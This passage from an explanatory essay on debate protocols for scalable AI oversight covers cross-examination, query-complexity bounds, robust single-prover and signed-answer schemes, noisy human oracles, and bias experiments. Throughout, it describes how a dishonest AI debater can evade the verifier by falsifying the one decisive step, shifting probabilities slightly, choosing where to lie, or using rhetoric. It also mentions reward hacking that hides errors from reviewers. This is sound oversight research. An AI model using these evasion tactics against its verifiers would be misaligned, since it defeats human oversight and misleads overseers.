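Halving runs into the same problem when a configuration is too large for the judge to read. Alice can then describe the midpoint only loosely, and her description may fit one configuration if Bob challenges the first half and another if he challenges the second. With cross-examination, Bob can ask separate copies of Alice for single bits of the configuration at a given step. The copies cannot adapt their answers to the dispute, so their most common answers serve as a fixed transcript, even if nobody has written it down. Barnes and colleagues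 found that, for players with unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

Separate copies of a language model are easy to create. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the same model several times, or removing the earlier messages before asking the next question. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, study a related technique, restoring a saved state of the model, and warn that the guarantee fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the verifier does not restore. If Alice has written the whole transcript to a file that she cannot change, the verifier can read the entries directly from the file.

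### One error in ten steps

In a small example that works for both protocols, M determines whether all five clauses of a contract do what the client wants. M queries the oracle about one clause at each odd step and updates the result so far at each even step. The result stays at 1 only while every answer has been 1. Clause 4 is bad, so the true result is 0, but Alice claims the contract is fine and writes a false answer at step 7.

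| Step | Instruction | Earlier entries needed | True entry | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask about clause 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Copy entry 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ask about clause 2 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Write 1 if entries 2 and 3 are both 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Ask about clause 3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Write 1 if entries 4 and 5 are both 1 | 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Ask about clause 4 | none | 0 | **1** |
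| 8 | Write 1 if entries 6 and 7 are both 1 | 6, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Ask about clause 5 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Write 1 if entries 8 and 9 are both 1 | 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |

In the cross-examination protocol, Bob runs M, finds that Alice's transcript differs from the true one at steps 7, 8 and 10, and names step 7. The verifier asks the human judge whether clause 4 does what the client wants. The judge, having read only that one of the five clauses, answers no, and Bob wins.

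If Bob named step 8 instead, Alice would win. Entry 8 is false, but it follows correctly from entries 6 and 7 as Alice wrote them, and the verifier checks only whether it does. Bob therefore has to find the step where the error enters the transcript. If clause 4 had been good, Alice's transcript would have been correct, and Bob would have lost whichever step he named.

For halving, a configuration consists of the oracle's latest answer and the result so far. Alice first states the configuration after step 5 as 1 and 1. This matches Bob's run, so the error lies in steps 6 to 10, and Bob chooses those. Five steps do not divide evenly, so Alice states the configuration after step 7, again as 1 and 1. The true values are 0 and 1, so Bob chooses steps 6 and 7. Alice then correctly states the configuration after step 6 as 1 and 1, which leaves step 7. The verifier asks the judge the same question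 about clause 4, and Alice loses after three rounds.

Alice could try to avoid being caught by truthfully giving 0 and 1 for the configuration after step 7. But then the final result of 1 no longer follows, so the error must be in steps 8 to 10. The verifier can find an error at step 8 or 10 by simple logic, without asking anyone, but for an error at step 9 the judge has to answer a question about clause 5.

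### When Alice also proposes the solution

Both protocols check only whether Alice has carried out M correctly, not whether M was a good procedure. If the researcher's instructions for the caffeine review didn't exclude badly designed studies, Alice could follow the instructions perfectly and still reach a misleading answer, and Bob would have no error to point out. Users also often have a question but don't know a procedure for answering it.

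Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such cases with a witness, w, a proposed solution together with the argument for it. M becomes a procedure for checking solutions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the theorem covers its counterpart for computations that consult an oracle. In the caffeine example, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning. Alice supplies a research plan and a step-by-step justification as w. M checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then carries out the plan. Alice writes the transcript of this whole procedure, and the players continue with cross-examination. Bob can now dispute the choice of method as well as its execution.

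Theorem 7.1 shows that the verifier still needs O(l log T) time and a constant number of oracle queries. If a valid solution exists, an honest Alice presents it, and every step of the check passes. If none exists, M rejects whatever Alice proposes, so a transcript that ends in acceptance must contain a wrong entry, which Bob can find. Bob can win for the same reason when a valid solution exists but Alice proposes an invalid one, so the reward depends on the solution Alice offers.

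The theorem covers the players' time only after Alice has w, and finding a good plan may take far longer than checking it. Alice also wins the game with any w that M accepts, so she has no reason to look for a better one unless the instructions require it.

All of this assumes that people could check the complete argument, given enough time. Nobody has to do so, but a person must be able to judge every step. If Alice reaches an answer through a learned pattern that it cannot break down into such steps, the verifier has nothing to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to think that a suitable list of steps always exists. Human judgement is itself a computation, and by a widely held thesis, one general-purpose computer can imitate another with only a polynomial loss of speed. The essay adds that this loss may still make the list far too long for a model to write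 out.

### How few bits the verifier has to read

The 2023 theorems give the amount the verifier reads only up to a constant factor. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the individual bits. Let f be a function that turns n input bits into 0 or 1. One player argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1, and they take turns writing bits. The verifier then reads a limited number of bits from the input and the players' messages, and may choose each one based on those it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the verifier needs to read so that the player on the correct side can always win. The length of the debate doesn't count, and both players have unlimited computing power.

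An upper bound comes from cross-examination. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for instance by giving 1 only if both are 1. Its size is the number of gates. If a circuit computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log(size of the circuit) + 3.

To prove this, let Alice write down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob either accepts her values or names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. He may also name the output gate to show that Alice's own values lead to his answer. The verifier reads Bob's message, which is log(size) bits long, and then three more bits, which are Alice's values for the named gate and its two inputs. The verifier knows the layout of the circuit, so it can tell whether the gate is right. If Alice's final value is false, some gate must be the first with a wrong value. That gate's inputs are correct, so Bob can always find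 an error that the verifier will recognise.

The verifier reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits for 2²⁰ gates (a little over a million) and 24 bits for twice as many.

A procedure closer to halving makes the verifier read more bits on some circuits. The players start at the output gate and take turns pointing to the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of x. The verifier reads the whole path plus that bit, a total of one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the largest number of gates on any path. A circuit with 1,024 layers of 1,024 gates also has 2²⁰ gates, but the verifier reads 1,025 bits instead of 23.

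Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that a verifier reading only O(log n) bits can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each input length. One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. By the 2018 theorem, a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle any PSPACE problem by debate. A circuit of polynomial size can do this judge's calculation, even with an advice string. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob names one for the verifier to check. Because the circuit has polynomially many gates, naming one takes O(log n) bits, and the verifier reads only that many.

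For the other direction, suppose a verifier reads at most a·log n bits, for some constant a. There are fewer than nᵃ positions it might read, since each bit it reads at most doubles the possibilities for the next. A table of polynomial length can therefore list everything the verifier might do and serve as the advice string. The players can skip the rounds that the verifier could never read. This leaves a debate of polynomial length with a judge that runs in polynomial time, so the problem lies in PSPACE/poly.

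A similar count gives a lower limit on the number of bits the verifier must read. Suppose that f depends on every bit of its input, as parity does (it is 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s). A verifier that reads r bits has at most 2ʳ − 1 places where it might look. If n is larger than that, it never looks at some input bit i. Because f depends on bit i, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers. Suppose each player argues as it would on the input for which its side is right. The same exchange could then occur with either input, and the verifier would read the same bits and give the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the inputs. So r must be greater than log n, which means at least 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

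Letting the verifier choose bits at random hardly helps, since it still needs to read at least log n − 3 bits even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. This is compatible with an older result by Condon and colleagues, which Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2018) recall in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, that a randomised verifier can settle any PSPACE problem while reading a constant number of bits of the debate. That constant doesn't include the bits of the input, which the verifier can read freely.

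*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But its proofs show that 20 is the minimum for functions that depend on the whole input, and the upper bound grows with the size of the circuit. If the best known circuit has n³ gates, the upper bound for a million input bits is 63 queries, which is still very few. Raising the lower bound would be hard. Proving that some NP problem needs at least log n + 6 queries would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound on gates proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n.

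### One human answer and 20 bits of address

The 2023 paper guarantees a constant number of questions, while the 2026 paper proves that the amount the verifier reads must grow with log n. These are different quantities. Bob has to tell the verifier which of T places to look at, and giving each place its own address takes at least log T bits. But following an address takes no judgement, so a program can do it and then show the person the one step in dispute.

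| Length of the transcript | Bits needed to name one place | Questions to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 entries | 10 | at most 1 |
| 1,048,576 entries | 20 | at most 1 |
| 1,073,741,824 entries | 30 | at most 1 |

For a contract of 2,000 sentences, 11 bits are enough to name any sentence.

The 2026 results involve no human judgement, because the verifier can check any gate by logic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total, and whether O(log n) bits are still enough when the players' computing power is limited. For a circuit of feasible size, the players don't need unlimited computing power to achieve the bound of log(size) + 3, since Alice and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit once. They do need it for the PSPACE/poly result, because they first hold a debate of the 2018 kind, in which finding the winning moves can take exponential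 time.

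## Why an opponent has to point to the step

In halving and cross-examination, the verifier can settle a dispute with one check because Bob tells it where to look. But using Bob takes a lot of compute, because he has to redo Alice's work and be trained to find her mistakes. A developer might try to do without him by checking steps at random or by having Alice prove on her own that her answer is right.

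### Checking steps at random

Suppose that Alice's transcript has 10,000 steps and that a single wrong one decides the answer. A person who checks k different steps at random finds it with probability k/10,000. Ten checks find it 0.1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 9,500 checks. Random checks do much better when errors are common:

| Wrong steps among 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
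|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 30 |

Halving without Bob has the same weakness. Alice can still state the midpoint, but the verifier can't tell which half contains the error and has to guess. It needs to guess right about 13 times in a row to reach a lone error among 10,000 steps, so its chance is again about one in 10,000.

A penalty heavy enough to make up for rare detection can also make an honest Alice lose on average if the judge sometimes rejects good steps. Suppose an undetected flaw earns Alice 1, and she hides it so well that ten random checks find it in only one game in 1,000. The penalty then has to exceed 999 to deter cheating. If the judge wrongly rejects one good step in 1,000, ten checks would penalise an honest Alice in about 1% of games, and she would lose about 9 per game on average.

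Bob is rewarded for finding the error, so people don't have to search for it at random. He reruns all 10,000 steps by machine and names one of them, which takes 14 bits. Suppose there are 100,000 transcripts with one flaw each. If people check ten random steps in each transcript, they give a million answers and catch about 100 flaws. Checking only the step Bob names takes 100,000 answers and catches every flaw he finds.

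### What one prover can do for ordinary programs

For ordinary programs, complexity theory has a method that needs no opponent. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a single powerful prover, using random choices that the prover cannot predict, and tests whether the answers are consistent. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recall the best-known theorem about such proofs, IP = PSPACE, which shows that a polynomial-time verifier can settle any PSPACE problem by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. The 2018 debate theorem achieves the same with two provers.

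A probabilistically checkable proof lets the verifier read even less. The prover writes its solution in a special code, and the verifier reads just three bits of it, chosen at random. This test catches a false proof with some fixed probability, however long the proof is, and repeating the test makes catching one more likely.

Such a small test can work because the code spreads every error across the whole proof. One common method uses polynomials in arithmetic modulo a large prime. It treats the 10,000 entries of a transcript as a polynomial's values at the points 1 to 10,000. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 10,000 has those values, and it can be evaluated at every other point too. Changing one entry gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this degree agree on at most 9,999 points. If there are a billion points to choose from, a random one reveals the difference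 with a probability of more than 99.999%.

The verifier also has to test whether the encoded transcript follows the program's rules, so the rules have to be written as arithmetic. If x and y are bits, "x and y" becomes x · y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas still give a value when x is 7 or 5,000, which lets the verifier test them at the extra points. Writing these formulas requires the program's code.

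Later work made such proofs practical for the prover too. Doubly-efficient interactive proofs let a user give a long computation to an untrusted computer and check the result in far less time than running it would take. Doubly-efficient debate takes its name from these proofs. Blockchains already use related proof systems.

### Why a human judge breaks these proofs

Nobody can write a formula for what a lawyer would say about a clause. A lawyer can answer a question about clause 4 or clause 5, but the verifier also tests at extra points where there is no clause to ask about. The verifier can therefore use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

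A proof system relativises if its guarantees still hold when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. Cross-examination relativises because the verifier can ask the box the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the two classical theorems, IP = PSPACE and the theorem about three-bit proofs, are false once computations may consult a black box, so these theorems do not relativise. Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

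A cleverer single-prover system cannot solve the problem for computations in general. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) considers computations of t steps that query a random black box, and proves that for some of them the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t. Exchanging more messages does not help, and neither does assuming that a cheating prover has limited computing power. Even letting the verifier run longer than the original computation does not help, because time alone doesn't reveal what is in the box.

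The proof builds on the idea of two black boxes that differ in one random place. A contract with 10,000 clauses, all of which have to be good, shows how it works:

1. In one world, every clause is good. Alice proves this honestly, and the verifier must accept with probability at least 2/3.
2. In another world, one clause at a random position is bad. Alice pretends that it is good and sends exactly the messages she would send in the first world.
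3. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking about the bad clause. Nothing in Alice's messages depends on its position, so q questions hit it with probability at most q/10,000.
4. The verifier therefore accepts the bad contract with probability at least 2/3 − q/10,000. Keeping this at or below 1/3 takes at least 3,334 questions.

A single bad clause changes the answer, and the verifier can detect it only by asking about that clause. Bob can help because his message depends on whether there is a bad clause. If there is one, he names it, and one question confirms that he is right. If all the clauses are good, any clause he names passes the check.

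### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues would still prefer to avoid an opponent. They question some of the assumptions behind debate, and worry most about the assumption that one of the models is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

The impossibility result still allows a single prover if the output doesn't depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Alice then has to falsify more than that fraction to get a false result past the verifier, and random checks are likely to find errors that common.

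The verifier still has to make sure that Alice settles on her answers before she learns which ones it will check. One of the protocols does this with a hash:

1. Alice runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the verifier a hash of the list, which she cannot feasibly match to a different list later.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this hash that leads the computation to the output she claims. The oracle's answers are now ordinary data and the remaining steps are explicit code, so a classical proof works.
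3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. Alice reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

For ε = 0.01, the verifier needs 200 questions, whether the computation involved 10,000 or 10 million. If more than 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, all 200 checks miss them with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Chen and colleagues prove a looser limit of 1/2 on the protocol's total chance of accepting a false claim. Reducing the chance that all the checks miss to 1% takes 459 questions.

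Hashes protect only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues remove this restriction by using interactive proofs of proximity. In these proofs, the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and learns only that the list is close to one that would give the claimed output, which is enough if the computation is robust.

Verification is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer uses the results of one study to choose the next. The verifier then works backwards from the output, one level of questions at a time. At the start, Alice sends a checksum for each level, a short value computed from that level's list. The checksums are long enough that no two lists close to the right one share a checksum, so Alice can't switch between them during the checks.

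Chen and colleagues give the following query counts, where d is the number of levels and σ sets the reliability. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ).

| Setting | Computing power of a cheating Alice | Questions to the oracle | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | unlimited | O(σ/ε) | a constant times 100σ |
| Robust, d levels of questions | unlimited | O(σd/ε), up to logarithmic factors | a constant times 100σd, up to the same factors |
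| Robust, any questions, with hashes | limited | O(1/ε) | 200 |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | limited | 1 | 1 (needs no robustness) |

If people are the oracle, answering 200 questions per game takes a lot of their time. At one minute per question, the earlier example of 100,000 contracts would take about 167 working years, compared with ten months if Bob names one sentence in each contract. This also assumes that the contracts are robust.

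Guan and colleagues use rewinding so that the verifier needs O(1/ε) questions against an unlimited prover. The verifier restores Alice's saved state before each question about her list, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Rewinding avoids unproven cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on these assumptions now that they face increasing scrutiny from AI.

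Guan and colleagues tested the method with a copy of the image classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation queried it on up to 67 million random six-pixel views of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote. The verifier needed only 74 to 80 questions to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. But they had selected images where the vote was not close, with ε around 0.3. At ε = 0.01, the same reliability would take about 2,800 questions. They also acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

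### Black boxes with a formula behind them

Chen and colleagues' other setting allows any computation, even one that depends on every oracle answer, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point. These requirements make the error-spreading technique from the classical proofs usable again.

Alice commits to two polynomials, G for her questions and F for the answers. If all her answers are right, F(z) equals the oracle's value at G(z) for every z. If even one is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a small fraction of points. The verifier picks a random point u, has Alice reveal G(u) and F(u), and uses one oracle question to check that the oracle's value at G(u) equals F(u). With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 100, the two sides can agree on at most a million points. If u is chosen from 2¹²⁸ points, the chance that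 it is one of those is negligible.

A database can serve as such an oracle, because a standard construction extends any table of bits to a polynomial. Somebody has to compute the polynomial's value at a random point, which generally depends on every entry in the table. Human judgement has no known extension of this kind, so a lawyer who can judge every clause still can't answer a question about a random point u. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

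### A literature review and a contract

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers wouldn't mean much. Whether robustness holds depends on the task, and they leave open which realistic tasks satisfy it.

The conclusion of a literature review often holds even if a few human judgments are wrong. Suppose the caffeine review pools 1,000 studies of equal weight, with effects between −1 and 1, and a person judges whether each study is sound. Wrongly including or excluding ten studies moves the average effect by at most about 0.02. If the average is 0.2, the conclusion that it exceeds 0.1 holds despite any ten wrong answers, but if the average is 0.11, it might not. The conclusion is also fragile if one huge trial carries most of the weight. Alice can choose which studies to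 misjudge, so the conclusion has to withstand the ten most damaging errors, not just ten typical ones.

A contract in which every clause must be right is not robust, because one bad sentence changes the verdict. If the contract has 2,000 sentences, ε has to be below 1/2,000, and the protocol would need more than 4,000 questions, over twice as many as checking every sentence once. Chen and colleagues open their paper with the contract example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including the requirement that every passage be correct, but their protocols for robust computations don't reduce the work of checking such a contract.

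They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against random mistakes but does little against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 2,000 sentences, giving 202,000 answers. Alice can reverse the verdict by falsifying only 51 of them, all about the same sentence. That is about one answer in 4,000, so the protocol would need about 8,000 questions. Adding more people per sentence hardly changes this fraction.

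If a developer instead rewarded Alice for the share of good sentences, which is a robust quantity, the verifier could estimate that share by sampling sentences itself. A contract with one ruinous clause would still score 99.95%.

### Signed answers

The impossibility argument assumes that the verifier can confirm an oracle's answer only by asking the question again. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes that assumption by having the oracle sign its answers. Alice collects the signed answers as she works and then proves that they lead to her result. The verifier can check this proof without asking the oracle anything, even when the computation depends on every answer.

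Signing the output of a laboratory test or a database on trusted hardware takes little extra work. With human judgement, a person would have to answer and sign every question in Alice's computation, so a 10,000-question task would take 10,000 human answers. In debate, Alice predicts those answers instead, and her predictions are unsigned.

Chiesa and colleagues designed signed answers mainly to protect confidential data. An opponent can't protect it in general. In one of their examples, an employer wants to confirm that a worker is fit for a job without seeing the worker's medical records. If both debaters have the records, the dishonest one can reveal them. If only Alice has them, Bob and the verifier together amount to a single verifier, and Chiesa and colleagues prove that for some computations such a verifier has to learn the secret to check the claim.

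### What the opponent has to be able to do

Under the debate theorems, Bob can defeat a far more powerful Alice as long as every step of her transcript can be checked. He does not need to be truthful by nature, because when Alice is wrong, he wins by pointing to the error, though training still has to teach him to do so.

Bob can be useful even when he falls well short of what the theorems require. If he finds a lone error in 10,000 steps only 10% of the time, he is still 100 times as likely to find it as ten random checks, and he needs one human answer instead of ten. But random checks, unlike Bob, have a failure rate that is known beforehand and that Alice cannot influence. Because Alice trains against Bob, the errors she keeps making will tend to be ones he misses. If both players are copies of one model, they probably also share blind spots. For example, if the model wrongly believes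 that lawyers accept a certain kind of clause, Alice will write such clauses and Bob will not object to them.

A developer can therefore use random checks to monitor Bob. Suppose he overlooks a kind of mistake that affects 5% of steps. Ten checks in one transcript have a 40% chance of finding an example, and ten checks in each of ten transcripts have a more than 99% chance. The developer can then train Bob on the mistakes he missed. These checks would almost always miss a single error in a long contract, so catching it still depends on Bob.

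## When human answers vary or are wrong

Bob's objections and random checks both end with a person answering a question about one step. The protocols so far treat that answer as fixed and correct. But two lawyers may read the same clause differently, and the Canadian regulator read section 8.1 of the Rogers contract one way in 2006 and another way in 2007. Sometimes most people give the same wrong answer. Asking more people averages out disagreement but does not correct a mistake that most of them share, so the two problems need different remedies.

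Brown-Cohen and colleagues address disagreement in a separate result, Theorem 6.2, which treats the oracle as random. A randomly chosen person answers yes to each question with some probability, and every new answer is an independent draw. In the caffeine review, perhaps three quarters of people would say that a certain study contains a clear methodological flaw. The output of M, the procedure Alice is carrying out, is then random too. The theorem covers tasks where M outputs yes with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, and the debate has to determine which.

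### How tiny errors add up

When human answers vary, there is no single correct transcript, so Bob can't check Alice's entries by comparing them with his own. Alice instead states a probability for each human answer. The verifier can estimate these probabilities by polling people, but even very small errors can matter in a long computation.

Suppose M approves a contract with 2,000 clauses only if every clause passes. If everyone would pass every clause, M is certain to approve it. If each clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, M approves the contract only 14% of the time. Alice could therefore turn a probable rejection into a certain approval by overstating each clause's probability of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. A poll of 500 people about one of these clauses would find no objections 61% of the time.

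Theorem 6.2 excludes such cases with a condition on M. Let O be the human oracle and O′ any other oracle, for instance a set of slightly wrong predictions. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K · (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

K limits how much M can amplify small errors in the answers. A small K is a form of stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's parts change its conclusion only slightly. Every computation of T steps satisfies the condition for some K of order T, but many satisfy it for a much smaller K.

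| What M does | How people answer | Approximate K |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of many studies at random and reports the answer about it | any way | 1 |
| Takes the majority of 1,001 answers | 90% yes on each question | 2 to 3 |
| Takes the majority of 1,001 answers | almost evenly split on each question | 25 |
| Approves a contract only if all 2,000 clauses pass | nearly everyone passes each clause | 2,000 |

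The two majority votes use the same procedure, so K depends on the answers people give as well as on the instructions. The Lipschitz condition concerns small shifts in all the answers, unlike the robustness that single-prover protocols need, which concerns a few completely false ones.

### A protocol for answers that vary

Alice claims that M outputs yes with a probability of at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. They go through the T steps in order. At each step:

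1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the players supply the numbers, so neither choice can depend on the other.
3. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
4. Alice writes 1 if the result is no larger than her stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
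5. Bob may stop the game if he thinks her probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the game at a step, the verifier asks many people the question from that step. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number, and otherwise Bob wins. For a step that needs no human answer, the verifier computes the entry itself. If Bob never stops the game, Alice wins when the last entry is 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the caffeine review. Alice wants to leave out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Suppose she chooses 0.62 and Bob chooses 0.71. The sum is 1.33, and dropping the whole number gives 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out. In another run the result might be 0.9, and the study would stay in. If Bob thinks far fewer than three quarters of people would see a flaw, he stops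 the game, and the verifier asks people about this study alone.

The random draw prevents Alice from choosing convenient outcomes. Without it, she could truthfully state a probability of 3/4 for every doubtful study, then exclude the ones that contradict her conclusion and keep the rest. Each player contributes a number to the draw, and the result is random as long as at least one of those numbers is truly random, whatever the other player chooses.

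The proof has to leave room for small errors by everyone involved. It sets d to 150K, rounded up, and expresses each margin as a fraction of 1/d. An honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/(8d). The verifier's poll is also that accurate with a probability of at least 98%, so the two numbers differ by less than the verifier's tolerance of 1/(4d), and Alice survives the poll. Bob makes his own estimate at each step and stops the game if Alice's number differs from it by 1/(2d) or more. For K = 1, his behaviour works out as follows:

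| Error in Alice's stated probability | What an honest Bob does | Result of the poll if he stops the game |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 percentage points | almost never stops the game | could go either way |
| 0.25 to 0.5 points | may or may not stop it | Bob wins at least 98% of the time |
| 0.5 points or more | almost always stops it | Bob wins at least 98% of the time |

Any error that Bob misses is therefore almost certainly smaller than 1/d. If every error in a run is that small, the run is equivalent to running M with a slightly different oracle. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the probability of a yes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

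This also explains why completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5. When Alice is right, M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3. Subtracting 1/150 for her small errors, then allowing a 2% chance of a bad estimate somewhere in the transcript and a 2% chance of a misleading poll, leaves about 0.63, which is above 3/5. When Bob is right, M outputs yes with probability less than 1/3, and similar allowances raise this to at most 2/5. When the honest player loses, it is usually because M itself gave the less likely output.

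### Twenty million answers about one study

The verifier needs O(K²) human answers, and the honest players need O(K²T log T) time. If K stays fixed, the number of human answers does not grow as the work gets longer. The paper's protocol sets the number of answers at 192 · d² · ln 100. With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, so the verifier needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million, answers to the same question.

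| K | d | Tolerance | Human answers about the disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 1/60 | about 200,000 |
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | about 20 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | about 2 billion |

The number of human answers is "constant" in that it doesn't depend on T, but it can still be large. At one minute per answer, 20 million answers take about 166 working years, roughly 10,000 times as long as an expert would need to read a 2,000-sentence contract. If people answered all of M's oracle questions directly, they would give at most T answers, so with these constants and K = 1 the debate saves human effort only if M asks more than 20 million questions. In general, the saving disappears once K reaches about √T, because K² is then as large as T.

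The constants were chosen for the proof, not for practical use. They are large partly because the proof uses a cautious statistical bound. By the usual normal approximation, about 2 million answers would give the same accuracy. The proof also leaves a comfortable gap between 3/5 and 2/5. If d is 10 instead of 150, the same argument still gives the honest player slightly more than half (at least 0.54 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob), and the cautious bound falls to about 88,000 answers, which is still far too many for one game.

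Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the Lean version, the constants are different and the random numbers come from an outside source instead of the players. They advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

In the proof, each player also simulates 192 · d² · ln(100T) human answers at every step that needs one. For K = 1 and a million steps, that is about 80 million answers per step. A language model might be able to state the probability directly, but an honest Alice would have to predict what people would say to within a twelfth of a percentage point.

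In practice, a developer would probably poll a few people and accept a much wider tolerance. With 100 answers, a true share of 75% typically comes out between 71% and 79%. Such a poll can catch Alice if she says 75% and the truth is 40%, but not if she shifts every probability by two points. Whether the wider tolerance is safe depends on K, which nobody has measured for a realistic task. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore calls for experiments that make small changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol with human participants and measure how much the outcome changes. It notes that researchers may be unable to prove that their protocols are stable.

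### When most people are wrong

Theorem 6.2 treats whatever people say as the right answer to a question. Suppose a study is sound, but 90% of people would call it flawed because they misunderstand its statistics. Alice has to state 0.9 to pass a poll. If she states 0.1 because she knows the study is sound, Bob stops the game and wins, so training rewards her for predicting people's mistake. The theorem still holds, because completeness and soundness refer to the result that M would reach with these human answers.

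Polling more people makes the majority answer less reliable when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 101 people is wrong about 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. They distinguish errors on a random subset of questions from errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size. The arbitrary case is harder because the errors may fall where they do the most damage.

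Reward hacking makes a model's errors unlikely to stay random during training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

People also often make the same mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers judge GPT-4's answers to two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the model was usually right, and they could check its answers online. After checking, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Half also received research questions that the model wrote to help them test its claims, but these brought no overall benefit.

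In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people answered hard questions with the help of an older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. Showing people a short argument for each option raised their accuracy to 73%, only about the same as the model's. Neither experiment tested a debate over several turns.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story with a known culprit. They then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four tactics: anchoring the reader on early information, using logical fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon or making the speeches longer. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side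 that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The team applied the tactics equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the effect reflects the influence of rhetoric, not a preference for falsehood. It also kept a rewritten debate only if the changes swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The result therefore describes tactics that had passed a mild selection, and reinforcement learning could select much more strongly. The judges in this experiment also read six full speeches. A verifier that shows a person only one disputed step leaves less room for rhetoric, although Alice still writes some of the text that the person reads.

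### Letting Bob overrule some answers

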